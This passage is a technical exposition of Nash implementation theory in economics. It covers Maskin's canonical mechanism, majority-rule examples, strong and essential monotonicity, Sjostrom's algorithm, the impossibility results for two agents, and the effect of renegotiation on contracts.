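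**Every equilibrium outcome is recommended.** Take any equilibrium in θ* and call its outcome x. There are three cases.

1. *The integer game applies.* Every agent could get any outcome, and yet nobody deviates, so everybody ranks x top. No veto power then requires F to recommend x, though unanimity would do here.
2. *There is a single dissenter.* Everybody except the dissenter could get any outcome, so all but one of the agents, at least, rank x top. The dissenter may hate x, because he can choose only from a restricted set. This is where the proof needs the full strength of no veto power, which requires F to recommend x whatever the dissenter thinks of it.
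3. *There is a consensus on x and some state θ, which may be false.* Agent i could get anything in Lᵢ(x, θ) and does not want to, so in the true state he likes nothing in that set better than x. In other words, Lᵢ(x, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, θ*) for every agent i. The first rule applies only if F recommends x in θ. Monotonicity therefore requires F to recommend x in θ* as well.

In the third case, if F does not recommend x in θ*, monotonicity guarantees that some agent has a preference reversal, meaning there is an outcome b that he likes no better than x according to the report but really prefers to x. He can ask for b and the second rule gives it to him, so the lie is not an equilibrium. The designer can identify this agent in advance because she recorded him and b when she tested F for monotonicity.

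Agents can tell some lies in equilibrium, but these don't lead to a wrong outcome. If the agents misreport how one of them ranks two outcomes that he likes less than x, no lower contour set at x changes, so nobody has a reason to object, and F recommends x in the true state too.

In an economic environment, no two agents have the same top outcome, so the first two cases never arise and every equilibrium is a consensus. This requires that the integer game can give one agent the entire supply. If the designer limited the winner to a modest prize, several agents might agree on the best available outcome, and she would have to check again whether the rule selects it.

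### Majority rule with three voters

Three voters must choose between a and b. Each has a strict preference, so there are eight states. Three letters denote each state, so aab means that voters 1 and 2 prefer a and voter 3 prefers b. The designer wants the majority's choice.

Majority rule is monotonic because a winner keeps his majority if none of his supporters comes to prefer another candidate. With three voters, it also satisfies no veto power, because a candidate whom two voters rank first has a majority. The canonical mechanism therefore implements majority rule in Nash equilibrium.

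An ordinary majority ballot does not implement majority rule in Nash equilibrium. If the true state is aab, meaning two voters prefer a and one prefers b, a unanimous vote for b is still an equilibrium because no voter can change the result alone.

The corresponding lie in the canonical mechanism is for all three voters to send (b, abb, 0). They name b as the outcome and report that voter 2 prefers b, when he prefers a. Majority rule selects b in abb, so these messages form a consensus and the outcome is b. The table shows what each voter can do by changing his message.

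| Voter | Really prefers | Prefers, according to the report | Can get by changing his message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | b only |
| 2 | a | b | a or b |
| 3 | b | b | a or b |

Only voter 2 dissents, sending (a, aab, 0). According to the others' report he likes a less than b, so the second rule gives him a, which he really prefers. He could name a with any state and any number and still get it.

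Voter 1 would also like a, but asking for it would not change the outcome. The report already shows that he prefers a, so he would ask for it even if b truly had the majority. Voter 3 could get a by asking but does not want it.

Agreeing on any other false report in favour of b fails to be an equilibrium for the same reason. Only voter 3 really prefers b, so any report that gives b a majority must misrepresent voter 1 or voter 2, and a misrepresented voter can get a by dissenting. Agreeing on a false report isn't an equilibrium even if the report gives the right winner. If all three send (a, aaa, 0), voter 3 can ask for b, and he gets it because the report shows that he prefers a.

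After voter 2 has dissented from the first lie, the outcome is a, but the messages are still not an equilibrium because voter 3 can now get any outcome. He can send (b, abb, 1), which starts the integer game and wins it, since the others have both named 0. Voter 1 or voter 2 can then name a with the number 2. This contest never settles under the third rule, because the voters disagree about which outcome is best and each can always name a higher number than the others.

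The messages form a Nash equilibrium only when voters 1 and 2 both send (a, aab, 0), which gives them their favourite outcome. Voter 3 can send any message. If he asks for b, the outcome stays a, because he is the only dissenter and he prefers b to a under the reported preferences.

There are no other equilibria. No equilibrium can involve the integer game, because the voters do not all rank the same outcome top. If one voter dissents, the other two must both rank the outcome top, so the outcome must be a and the dissenter must be voter 3. The other two must report that a has the majority, because if they named b, voter 3 could get b by joining them. They must also report that voter 3 prefers b, since otherwise he could ask for b and get it. The only state that fits both conditions is aab.

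This complete list of equilibria also shows how much the agents must know. Voters 1 and 2 have to send the same description of all three voters' preferences, including those of voter 3, whose help they don't need. In an ordinary ballot, each would only have to know their own preferences.

### Shortening the messages

The whole numbers in the integer game have no upper limit, so each agent has infinitely many messages. Maskin and Sjostrom use a version with the numbers 1 to n, where n is the number of agents. When the third rule applies, the designer adds up the numbers and subtracts n until the result is between 1 and n. The agent with that number wins and gets the outcome he named. If three voters name 1, 3 and 3, the sum is 7, which reduces to 1, so voter 1 wins. Voter 2 could have won by naming 1, because the sum would have been 5, which reduces to 2.

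This is the *modulo game*. Whatever numbers the others name, each agent has exactly one number that makes him the winner, so the proof works as before. In the example with three voters, each now has 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 messages. But the game is no more natural than the original, and the proof doesn't establish whether people would play either game as predicted.

Most of a message's length comes from describing the state. Saijo (1988), in *Strategy Space Reduction in Maskin's Theorem*, cut this description to two rankings, the agent's own and the next agent's. Each agent's ranking is therefore reported by both that agent and the one before, so the designer can set aside any one agent's message and still have a report of everyone's ranking from the others.

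Saijo's shorter reports greatly reduce the number of possible messages, even in small elections. Suppose seven voters may rank three candidates in any strict order, and the designer wants to implement the weak Pareto rule, which satisfies both conditions. If every voter reports the whole state, along with a candidate and one of 7 numbers, each voter has 279,936 × 3 × 7, or about 5.9 million, possible messages. With Saijo's reports, each voter has 6 × 6 × 3 × 7 = 756.

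The designer may not need the agents' full rankings. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the agents can announce lower contour sets instead, as Richard McKelvey showed in 1989, because the second rule uses only those sets. For the market rule, they cite simple mechanisms in which each consumer proposes a bundle of goods and a set of prices.

### Who completed the proof

Three economists filled the gap in Maskin's 1977 proof. Steven Williams was first, with work he circulated in 1984 and published in 1986. Repullo published a shorter proof in 1987, which Maskin called "especially elegant" in his Nobel lecture. Saijo published his in 1988, although he had already given a complete proof in a 1985 discussion paper, *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin–Williams Theorem*.

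According to Saijo, the earlier results assumed finitely many outcomes, each of which the rule recommended in at least one state. To handle an infinite set of outcomes, Williams needed a further restriction on the set. Saijo's proof works for sets of any size.

The assumption that the rule recommends every outcome in some state probably comes from the messages that Maskin and Williams used. In their mechanisms, an agent could name only an outcome that the rule recommended in the state he reported, so a dissenter may be unable to name the outcome he needs. In the energy example, the authority's rule recommends only oil and gas, but breaking up a lie in either direction takes nuclear power or coal. Saijo let the agents name any outcome, and so do the three rules above.

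Palfrey regards such general mechanisms as "vehicles for proving existence theorems", not as advice on the details of an organisation, and hopes that a designer could remove much of their complexity in most applications. Serrano likewise describes the integer game as a method of proof and says that more realistic mechanisms are available for specific problems. One example is the energy authority's table, which gives each consumer two messages and requires neither a report of the state nor a number. However, the designer must work out each of these simpler mechanisms afresh, whereas the general mechanism's three rules apply unchanged to any monotonic social choice rule that satisfies no veto power.

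## What to do when no veto power fails

A rule that fails the no veto power condition may still be implementable, sometimes by a simple procedure. Suppose ten people must settle on one probability for an event, and each wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to his own belief. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the group adopts the average. If nine of them believe 0.95 and the tenth believes 0.1, the only equilibrium outcome is 0.9, because the nine all submit 1 and the tenth submits 0. Nine of the ten rank 0.95 top, but the rule that this procedure implements does not select it, so the rule violates no veto power. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) shows that, for people with logarithmic utility, averaging leads to the prices of a parimutuel betting market, where the money staked on each result sets the odds, and that these prices also violate the condition.

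So no veto power asks for more than it has to. Monotonicity alone, on the other hand, asks for too little.

### A monotonic rule that no mechanism can implement

Maskin proved this with a rule for three agents and three outcomes, where every strict ranking is possible. The rule recommends a whenever agent 1 ranks a first, b whenever he ranks b first, and c whenever he does not rank c last and no other outcome is better than c for everybody. The rule is monotonic because a recommended outcome still meets its condition if it falls behind no other outcome in any agent's ranking. If the outcome is a or b, it is still agent 1's favourite. If it is c, agent 1 still ranks something below it, and no other outcome can have become better for everybody.

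Three of the possible states are enough to cause trouble:

| | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 | The rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | b, c, a | c, a, b | b and c |
| State 2 | b, a, c | c, a, b | b |
| State 3 | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |

Suppose some mechanism implements the rule. In state 1 it must have an equilibrium that produces c. Agent 1 prefers b to c in that state, so his attainable set contains c and perhaps a, but cannot contain b.

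- If agent 1 can get a, let the true state be 3. Agents 2 and 3 send the same messages as in the state 1 equilibrium, and agent 1 sends the message that brings a. He can do no better, since b is out of his reach and he prefers a to c. Agents 2 and 3 have their favourite. This is an equilibrium, and its outcome is wrong.
- If agent 1 cannot get a, let the true state be 2, and let everybody send the same messages as in the state 1 equilibrium. Agent 1 cannot change the outcome, and agents 2 and 3 have their favourite, c. This too is an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

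The designer has to offer agent 1 outcome a so that he can break up the lie in state 2, but the same offer creates an unwanted equilibrium in state 3. In that equilibrium of the canonical mechanism, agents 2 and 3 report state 1 and name c, while agent 1 asks for a and gets it. Under no veto power this outcome would not be a failure, because the rule would have to recommend a in state 3, where two of the three agents rank it first.

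Full implementation is impossible here, but a designer who would accept any of the recommended outcomes can let agent 1 choose, because his favourite is always one of them.

### Deleting the awkward outcomes

The argument against offering a in that example works for any rule. Suppose F recommends a in state θ, and b is in agent j's lower contour set Lⱼ(a, θ). Maskin and Sjostrom call b an *awkward* outcome for j if there is a state θ′ in which

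- j likes nothing in Lⱼ(a, θ) better than b,
- every other agent ranks b top, and
- F does not recommend b.

If j could get b by deviating, then in θ′ he would do so, and nobody would want to deviate from the result. So a mechanism that implements F must keep b out of j's attainable set at any equilibrium that produces a in θ.

The repair is to delete all such outcomes and test the rule again. Write Cᵢ(a, θ) for what remains of Lᵢ(a, θ) without agent i's awkward outcomes. The rule is *strongly monotonic* if, for every outcome a and every two states θ and θ′,

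a ∈ F(θ) and Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i together imply a ∈ F(θ′).

The designer looks for a preference reversal as before, but she may no longer use an awkward outcome as the test outcome. Every implementable rule is strongly monotonic. The proof for ordinary monotonicity still works because the attainable sets must fit inside the smaller sets. If a rule satisfies no veto power, it has no awkward outcomes, so strong and ordinary monotonicity are the same test.

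Maskin's counterexample fails the stronger test. Because of state 3, outcome a is awkward for agent 1 at outcome c in state 1, so the designer deletes it and agent 1's set shrinks from {a, c} to {c}. Only agent 1's ranking changes between states 1 and 2, and a is the only outcome that overtakes c, so no reversal remains after the deletion.

### Two rules that pass

Maskin and Sjostrom apply the test to two rules from Maskin's survey *The theory of implementation in Nash equilibrium* (1983). In one, three voters may rank a, b and c in any strict order. The rule recommends a if a majority prefers a to b, and b otherwise. It also recommends c if all three rank c first. No veto power fails because the rule does not recommend c when only two voters rank it first.

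| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| Voter 3 | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| The rule recommends | a | a |

Suppose the designer uses the canonical mechanism unchanged, the true state is 2, and voters 1 and 2 report state 1 and name a. According to their report, voter 3 likes c less than a, so the mechanism lets him have c if he asks for it. In state 2 he prefers c to a and cannot get b, so he asks for c. Voters 1 and 2 now have their favourite, so no voter gains by changing his message, and c is an equilibrium outcome even though the rule does not recommend it.

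So c is awkward for voter 3, and the designer deletes it, leaving him only a. The remaining outcomes are enough to implement the rule. The rule stops choosing a only when a majority comes to prefer b, so some voter must have switched from preferring a to preferring b. That voter can ask for b, which is never awkward for him, because b has a majority if both other voters rank it first. Similarly, the rule stops choosing c only when some voter comes to rank a or b first. He can ask for his new favourite, which is not awkward either, since the rule chooses a or b whenever all three voters rank it first. The rule is therefore strongly monotonic. The designer can implement it by changing only one part of the canonical mechanism, so that a lone dissenter j gets the outcome he asks for only if it is in Cⱼ(a, θ).

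The other rule protects a status quo. Suppose three or more business partners are considering a move, and the rule recommends every site that all of them like at least as well as their present office. Each partner has a veto, since he can block a move that all the others rank first, but there are no awkward outcomes. If the rule recommends site a in state θ, every partner j likes a at least as well as the present office, so the present office is in Lⱼ(a, θ). Suppose that in another state j likes nothing in that set better than site b, and everybody else ranks b top. Then all the partners like b at least as well as the present office, and the rule recommends b. The rule is also monotonic, because if a recommended site does not fall behind any alternative in any partner's ranking, all the partners still like it at least as well as the present office. The canonical mechanism therefore implements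 the rule unchanged.

This rule always recommends staying put, even when every partner wants the same new site. The designer can do better by also requiring that no other site be better for everybody, as the weak Pareto rule does. A site that all partners but one rank first meets that requirement, so there are still no awkward outcomes. Both parts of the combined rule are monotonic, so the combined rule is too, and she can implement it.

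### The exact conditions

Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, gave the first condition that is both necessary and sufficient for three or more agents. *Condition μ*, as economists call it, requires that certain sets of outcomes exist. One set, B, stands for everything the mechanism can produce. For every agent i, state θ and recommended outcome a, there is also a set Cᵢ(a, θ) inside B. It stands for what i can get at the equilibrium that produces a, so i must like nothing in it better than a in state θ. The sets must meet three requirements in every state θ*:

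1. If no agent i likes anything in Cᵢ(a, θ) better than a, then F recommends a.
2. If agent i likes nothing in Cᵢ(a, θ) better than b, which is in that set, and no other agent likes anything in B better than b, then F recommends b.
3. If b is in B and no agent likes anything in B better than b, then F recommends b.

These three cases correspond to the consensus, the lone dissenter and the integer game in the canonical mechanism. To see that the condition is necessary, take a mechanism that implements F, let B be the set of all outcomes it can produce, and let the Cᵢ be its attainable sets. In each of the three cases, the outcome is then an equilibrium outcome in θ*, so F must recommend it. To show that the condition is sufficient, one runs the canonical mechanism with B in place of the full set of outcomes and the Cᵢ in place of the lower contour sets.

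The hard part is finding the sets. Sjostrom published an algorithm in 1991 that constructs them:

1. Delete every outcome that all agents rank top in some state where F does not recommend it. Repeat this with the outcomes that are left until there is nothing more to delete. What remains is B.
2. For each recommended outcome and each agent, take the part of his lower contour set that lies in B, and delete the awkward outcomes. For this purpose, an outcome counts as top if nothing in B is better.
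3. Look for awkward outcomes again in the smaller sets, and continue until there are none.
4. Test monotonicity on the sets that remain, checking that each recommended outcome is still in its own sets.

Step 1 matters if, for example, the rule chooses between a and b by majority and never recommends c. If all the voters ranked c first, they could settle on it in the integer game, so the mechanism must never produce c.

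Step 3 is necessary because deleting one outcome can make another awkward. Suppose a dissenter could ask for b or d instead of a. In some state he prefers b to d and d to a, everybody else ranks d top, and the rule does not recommend d. He won't accept d while he can get b. If the designer deletes b because it is awkward in some other state, he will accept d, so she must delete d too. When every strict ranking is possible, a strongly monotonic rule needs only one round of deletions, and strong monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation with three or more agents. *Nash implementation theory* (Korpela 2010) combines condition μ with the idea behind the algorithm to get a single necessary and sufficient condition that generalises monotonicity.

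Danilov's condition of 1992 works from the opposite direction, keeping only outcomes that the rule recommends in a suitable state. An outcome b in Lᵢ(a, θ) is *essential* for agent i if there is a state in which F recommends b and everything that i likes no better than b belongs to Lᵢ(a, θ). A rule is *essentially monotonic* if it passes the monotonicity test with only the essential outcomes in each set. In the example of majority voting with c, outcome c is not essential for voter 3 at a in state 1. The rule recommends c only when he ranks it first. He then likes b no better than c, but b is not in his lower contour set at a in state 1. Both methods therefore remove c.

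Danilov proved that, when there are at least three agents and every strict ranking is possible, a rule is implementable if and only if it is essentially monotonic. Takehiko Yamato showed that essential monotonicity is sufficient on any list of states, but necessary only if the list is large enough. Palfrey also warns that it may not be necessary on a restricted list.

The energy authority's rule, which picks oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, shows how much the warning matters. If we add a third consumer, Carol, who ranks coal first and has the same preferences in both states, no two consumers share a favourite in either state. No veto power then holds trivially, and the rule is still monotonic, so Maskin's theorem applies. But the rule never recommends coal or nuclear power, so neither can be essential. Because those were the only test outcomes, the rule fails essential monotonicity.

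### Rules that treat all outcomes alike

A rule is *neutral* if swapping two outcomes in everybody's ranking also swaps them in the rule's recommendations. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that if there are at least three agents, and either all strict rankings or all rankings including ties are possible, a neutral rule is implementable if and only if it is monotonic.

A neutral and monotonic rule has no awkward outcomes. To prove this, suppose F recommends a in θ, and in θ′ agent j likes nothing in Lⱼ(a, θ) better than b, while everybody else ranks b top. If we swap a and b in every ranking in θ′, everybody else ranks a top, and j likes nothing in Lⱼ(a, θ) better than a. Compared with θ, a has not fallen below any outcome in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity requires F to recommend a. Swapping the two outcomes back gives θ′, where neutrality requires F to recommend b.

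The status quo rule, majority voting with c and Maskin's counterexample are not neutral, since each treats one outcome differently from the rest. Most voting rules are neutral, including the scoring rule that gives a candidate one point for each voter who does not rank that candidate last. With seven voters and eight candidates, this scoring rule is also monotonic, so it is implementable there even though it fails the no veto power condition. Doğan and Koray give a mechanism for it with short messages, in which each voter lists two candidates in order and adds a positive whole number.

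- If all the voters put the same candidate first, that candidate wins.
- If one voter alone puts someone else first, he gets to choose between the two candidates on the next voter's list, by sending an odd or an even number.
- Otherwise the voter with the highest number gets the candidate he put first.

In the intended equilibrium, every voter lists the winner first and the previous voter's last choice second. A dissenter can then choose only between the winner and his own last choice. If the voters instead agree on a candidate whom one of them ranks last, that voter can dissent and get the second candidate on the next voter's list, whom he must prefer.

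When all rankings, including ties, are possible, a monotonic rule is implementable with three or more agents if, whenever it recommends an outcome, it also recommends every outcome that all agents like just as much. The mechanism that implements it still works if the designer later finds that some rankings cannot occur.

### Choosing a test

With three or more agents, the right test depends mostly on how many rankings the designer can exclude.

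| Setting | Test | What the result settles |
|---|---|---|
| At least three agents always want more of a private good | Monotonicity | Whether the rule is implementable |
| The rule satisfies no veto power | Monotonicity | Whether the rule is implementable |
| Every strict ranking is possible and the rule is neutral | Monotonicity | Whether the rule is implementable |
| Every strict ranking is possible and the rule is not neutral | Strong or essential monotonicity | Whether the rule is implementable |
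| Only some rankings are possible | Strong monotonicity | A rule that fails is not implementable |
| | Essential monotonicity | A rule that passes is implementable |
| | Sjostrom's algorithm | Whether the rule is implementable |

When the list of states is restricted, it makes sense to look for awkward outcomes first. The designer needs to check only the states in which all agents but one share a top outcome that the rule does not recommend, which may be very few. Essential monotonicity can then confirm that a rule is implementable, but failing it, as the energy rule does, doesn't prove that a rule can't be implemented. The full algorithm is worth running only when a rule passes strong monotonicity and fails essential monotonicity.

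If a monotonic rule fails these tests, the designer can still implement it by using lotteries when the agents disagree. Bochet, in a separate paper from the one on the market rule, shows that monotonicity is then enough for three or more agents under a mild restriction on preferences, which strict rankings always satisfy. Maskin's counterexample shows why lotteries help. In state 3, agents 2 and 3 report state 1 and name c, and agent 1 asks for a. If he gets a lottery with equal chances of a and c, he prefers that to c, but agents 2 and 3 want a for certain. Either of them would gain by starting the integer game, so the messages are no longer an equilibrium. In state 2, the same lottery still gives agent 1 a reason to expose the lie. The designer never has to draw the lottery in equilibrium, but the agents must believe that she would.

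## What changes when there are only two agents

Complete information is easiest to defend when two people sign a contract and then watch each other carry it out, as the home owner and the contractor do. Moore and Repullo call the two-agent model "the leading case for applications to contracting and bargaining". Maskin's theorem does not cover this case because it requires at least three agents. With two agents, there may be no mechanism that implements a monotonic rule, even if the agents know everything about each other.

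### When two reports conflict

With only two agents, the designer cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is false, so the outcome she chooses has to deter both.

The example of the two towns and their bridge shows how hard this can be. The upper town values only the upstream site, at 3 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The lower town values only the downstream site, at 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. Suppose the bridge must go at one of the two sites, the towns can pay each other, and the designer wants the more valuable site with no payment. This rule is monotonic because outcomes with payments provide the preference reversals that monotonicity requires.

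Suppose the upper town reports state 1 and the lower town reports state 2, so that each claims the state that would bring it the bridge. If the state is really 1, the lower town is lying. It would have got 0 by telling the truth, so to deter the lie, the outcome must be worth no more than 0 to it. If the state is really 2, the upper town is lying, and the outcome must be worth no more than 0 to that town. If the designer builds upstream, the upper town gets a bridge worth 1 to it in state 2, so it has to pay at least 1. The lower town receives that money and therefore gains from lying in state 1. If she builds downstream, the same problem arises with the towns exchanged, so no outcome she can choose deters both towns from lying.

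The argument applies to every mechanism, whatever its messages are. Suppose F recommends a in state θ and a′ in state θ′. A mechanism that implements F must have an equilibrium (m₁, m₂) in θ that produces a, and an equilibrium (m₁′, m₂′) in θ′ that produces a′. Let b be the outcome when agent 1 sends m₁ and agent 2 sends m₂′. In state θ, agent 2 could bring about b by switching from m₂ to m₂′, so he must like b no better than a. In state θ′, agent 1 could bring about b by switching from m₁′ to m₁, so he must like b no better than a′. In symbols,

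b ∈ L₂(a, θ) ∩ L₁(a′, θ′).

Maskin and Sjostrom call the requirement that such an outcome exist for every pair of recommended outcomes *weak non-empty lower intersection*. The energy authority's rule meets it. If Alice acts as if the state were 1 and Bob as if it were 2, the outcome is coal, which Bob likes less than oil in state 1 and Alice likes less than gas in state 2. Nuclear power serves the same purpose when Alice acts as if the state were 2 and Bob as if it were 1.

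The designer can meet the requirement by making the town that gets the bridge pay the other town 1. If both towns claim the bridge, she builds it downstream and the lower town pays the upper town 0.5. A false claim then earns 0.5 for the lower town in state 1 or the upper town in state 2, whereas an honest report would have earned it 1.

Deterring both agents is necessary but not sufficient. A blackout that everybody hates deters any deviation, but it also makes any lie the agents agree on an equilibrium. The outcome chosen when their reports conflict can also be an unwanted equilibrium in some third state. Moore and Repullo's full condition for two agents adds a requirement to condition μ. For each pair of recommended outcomes, some outcome must belong to both of the relevant sets Cᵢ, and F must recommend it in any state where neither agent prefers anything else in his set. Dutta and Sen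 (1991) also give an exact condition in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*. Echenique and Núñez remark that such conditions can be difficult to check, and Sjostrom's algorithm helps here too.

### Why unrestricted rankings lead to a dictator

Maskin, and Hurwicz and Schmeidler, proved that when there are two agents and the designer cannot rule out any strict ranking of the outcomes, every weakly Pareto optimal rule that a mechanism can implement is dictatorial. A rule is weakly Pareto optimal if it never recommends an outcome when another is better for both agents. Maskin and Sjostrom give a three-step proof.

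1. For every outcome a, one of the agents can always get a, whatever the other sends. Suppose not. Then agent 2 has a message m₂ against which agent 1 cannot get a, and agent 1 has a message m₁ against which agent 2 cannot get a. Let x be the outcome of (m₁, m₂). In a state where both agents rank a first and x second, neither can improve on x by changing his own message, so x is an equilibrium outcome. But a is better for both, so the rule cannot recommend x.
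2. The same agent can always get every outcome. Suppose instead that agent 1 can always get a and agent 2 can always get b. In a state where agent 1 ranks a first and agent 2 ranks b first, agent 1 would leave any equilibrium that did not produce a, and agent 2 would leave any that did not produce b. So there is no equilibrium, although the rule recommends something in every state.
3. One agent can therefore get whatever he likes, and every equilibrium gives him his favourite.

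The impossibility result for two agents goes further than the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that pick a single outcome from at least three. It also covers rules that recommend several outcomes, and it applies even when there are only two to choose from. Suppose two people choose between *a* and *b*, and the designer accepts either outcome when they disagree. If agent 1 prefers *a* and agent 2 prefers *b*, a mechanism needs one equilibrium that produces *a* and another that produces *b*. Now let agent 1 play his part in the first equilibrium and agent 2 play his part in the second. If the result is *b*, agent 2 would gain by deviating from the first equilibrium. If it is *a*, agent 1 would gain by deviating from the second. No mechanism can therefore implement this rule for two people, but the canonical mechanism implements it for three or more.

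When the outcomes form a continuum, such as tax rates from 0 to 1, it is natural to exclude rankings that jump between neighbouring rates, and the proof no longer applies directly. Echenique and Núñez show that if the mechanism is continuous, so that small changes in the messages cause only small changes in the rate, any Pareto optimal rule it implements is still dictatorial. Their proof uses preferences with two peaks, so it does not settle the case in which each person likes a rate less the further it is from his favourite.

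Lotteries can avoid the dictatorship result. *A solution to the two-person implementation problem* proposes *strike mechanisms*, in which each player vetoes a fixed number of outcomes and one of the rest is chosen at random. Suppose there are three outcomes and each player has one veto. If agent 1 ranks them a, b, c and agent 2 ranks them c, b, a, agent 1 strikes c, agent 2 strikes a, and b remains. If both rank them a, b, c, the only equilibrium outcome is a, with one player striking b and the other c. The dictatorship proof fails at step 1 because when both players strike a, the result is a lottery between b and c, which nobody can rank above both b and c. A player who prefers b to c does better by striking c, which leaves b for certain. For strict rankings, and under a weak condition on how people compare lotteries, these mechanisms implement a class of Pareto efficient rules, and the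 equilibrium outcome is never random.

### When the designer can take something away

The designer's task is much easier if she can make both towns forfeit money that then benefits neither of them. She can then implement her original rule, which chooses the more valuable site with no payment, by asking each town to report the state. The table lists the upper town's payoff first, then the lower town's.

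| Upper reports, lower reports | Outcome | Payoffs in state 1 | Payoffs in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | upstream | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 | downstream; upper forfeits 1, lower forfeits 2 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2, 1 | upstream; upper pays lower 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 2, 2 | downstream | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

In each state, the only equilibrium is for both towns to tell the truth. If both report state 1 when the state is 2, the lower town gains by contradicting the report, because it then gets a bridge worth 3 at a cost of 2. In state 1 the bridge is worth only 1, so the lower town would lose by contradicting a true report.

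Maskin and Sjostrom note that lower intersection holds automatically in most economic environments. When a buyer and a seller trade a divisible good, monotonicity is usually easy to satisfy as well. Suppose a change in the state raises the value the buyer places on an extra unit, or the seller's cost of making one. Wherever trade takes place, the buyer or the seller then reverses their ranking of some pair of contracts, so monotonicity restricts the rule only where the recommended trade is zero.

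Maskin and Sjostrom give a mechanism without an integer game for two people dividing a fixed supply of goods. If all the usual preferences are possible, it implements every monotonic rule that always gives both people something. Each person must announce a state and an allocation that gives both people something.

1. *Agreement.* The two messages are the same, and F recommends the allocation in the announced state. Each person gets his share of it.
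2. *Objection.* The two reports agree about one person's preferences but differ about the other's. Call the person whose preferences are in dispute the objector. He gets the bundle he proposes for himself, provided that the other person's report implies that he likes it no better than the bundle the other proposes for him. The other person gets nothing.
3. *Everything else.* Both get nothing.

The designer still cannot tell who is lying, but she no longer needs to. Each person can object only to what the other says about him, and he cannot gain by objecting if that description is true, so a truthful agreement is an equilibrium. If the two agree on a false state and an allocation that F recommends in that state but not in the true one, monotonicity guarantees that one of them can gain by objecting. A disagreement is never an equilibrium, because it leaves at least one person with nothing,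 and he can get the bundle the other proposed for him by repeating the other's proposal but describing his own preferences differently. Proposals have to give both people something, because otherwise each could propose that nobody get anything, and neither could do better by changing his proposal.

In Serrano's market, suppose the state is 2 and both consumers report state 1, where the rule gives each of them (6, 6). The second consumer can object and ask for (7, 5), which he prefers to (6, 6) in the true state. The designer grants the request because, according to the first consumer's report, the second consumer likes (7, 5) less than (6, 6). The first consumer gets nothing, and 5 units of one good and 7 of the other go to waste.

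With two people, the designer can also implement a rule that always picks exactly one Pareto optimal allocation and makes neither person a dictator, if she can rule out some preferences. Dutta and Sen use their condition to find suitable restrictions. Maskin and Sjostrom's example assumes that each consumer would buy more of both goods if he were richer. The designer draws a downward-sloping line through the possible allocations and picks the one Pareto optimal point on it. In Serrano's market, she could require each consumer to get 12 units in total. In state 1, each gets (6, 6). In state 2, the first gets about (4.97, 7.03) and the second about (7.03, 4.97).

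### When the agents can undo the punishment

These punishments are wasteful. If the two towns are about to forfeit money and build in the wrong place, they can abandon the mechanism and agree on something better for both. Suppose the state is 1, the upper town reports it honestly, and the lower town reports state 2. The mechanism would leave each town with −1. Building upstream without forfeits would give them 3 in total. If they split the gain of 5 evenly, each ends up with 1.5. The lower town therefore lies, since it would have got only 0 by being honest.

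Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, treat renegotiation as a process the designer cannot control. In each state, it turns any outcome the mechanism prescribes into some final outcome. They assume that the agents can predict this final outcome, that it is Pareto optimal, and that no agent likes it less than the prescribed one. The designer then has to apply the theory to final outcomes.

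When agents can renegotiate an outcome, how they bargain can decide whether a rule is implementable. Maskin and Moore give an example with three outcomes in which agent 1 always prefers a to c and c to b. Agent 2 ranks them c, a, b in the first state and b, a, c in the second, and the rule recommends a in the first state and b in the second. Without renegotiation, the designer can let agent 2 choose between a and b. With renegotiation, agent 2 may choose b in the first state, where it is the worst outcome for both agents. If they then renegotiate to a, the rule is still implemented. If they renegotiate to c, agent 2 gets his favourite outcome by choosing b, and no other mechanism implements the rule either.

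Renegotiation leads to an efficient outcome, but it still matters because contracts also fix who gets what, to share risk or to reward effort. Maskin and Moore's main application is a contract meant to reward effort. A seller owns a good that is worth nothing to her. Suppose it is worth 40 to a buyer, and would be worth 100 if the seller first invested 40 in it. The investment adds 60 in value and costs 40, so she should make it. Both parties can see whether she has, but no court can. They are risk neutral and split the gain evenly when they bargain.

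Without a contract, the price is 50 if the seller invests and 20 if she does not. Investing costs her 40 and raises the price by only 30, so she does not invest. A contract could fix the price at 99 and let the buyer refuse delivery. If renegotiation were impossible, he would accept only an improved good, and the seller would earn 59 after paying for the investment. But if they can renegotiate, he can refuse the improved good too and then negotiate a price of 50, so the seller still does not invest.

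No other contract does better. Let P₁₀₀ be what the buyer finally pays if the good is worth 100, and P₄₀ what he pays if it is worth 40. Suppose the buyer acts as if the good were worth 40 and the seller acts as if it were worth 100. Any contract then leads, in effect, to trade at some price p with probability λ, and otherwise to no trade and a payment of q by the buyer. If they do not trade, they renegotiate, and the buyer pays a further 50 if the good is worth 100 or 20 if it is worth 40.

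- When the good is worth 100, the buyer must not gain by acting as if it were worth 40, so P₁₀₀ ≤ λp + (1 − λ)(q + 50).
- When it is worth 40, the seller must not gain by acting as if it were worth 100, so P₄₀ ≥ λp + (1 − λ)(q + 20).

Subtracting gives P₁₀₀ − P₄₀ ≤ 30(1 − λ). So no contract can reward the investment with more than 30, and the investment costs 40. The limit is 30 because the gains from bargaining are split evenly. If the seller got a share s of those gains, the limit would be 60s, and she would invest even without a contract if s were more than two-thirds.

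The two inequalities are the lower intersection requirement applied to final outcomes. They are so restrictive here because the final payoffs always add up to the same total, so punishing one party rewards the other. Maskin and Moore prove that in such cases this requirement, together with the requirement that honest behaviour lead to a recommended outcome, is necessary and sufficient for implementation. Letting the parties move in turn or using a stricter notion of equilibrium does not help.

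To show that this approach is too pessimistic, Joel Watson proposed *non-forcing* contracts, which leave the decision to trade to the parties. *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation* (Serrano, 2004) replies that under full implementation these contracts fail exactly when the designer goes beyond Maskin and Moore's limits, because unwanted equilibria appear.

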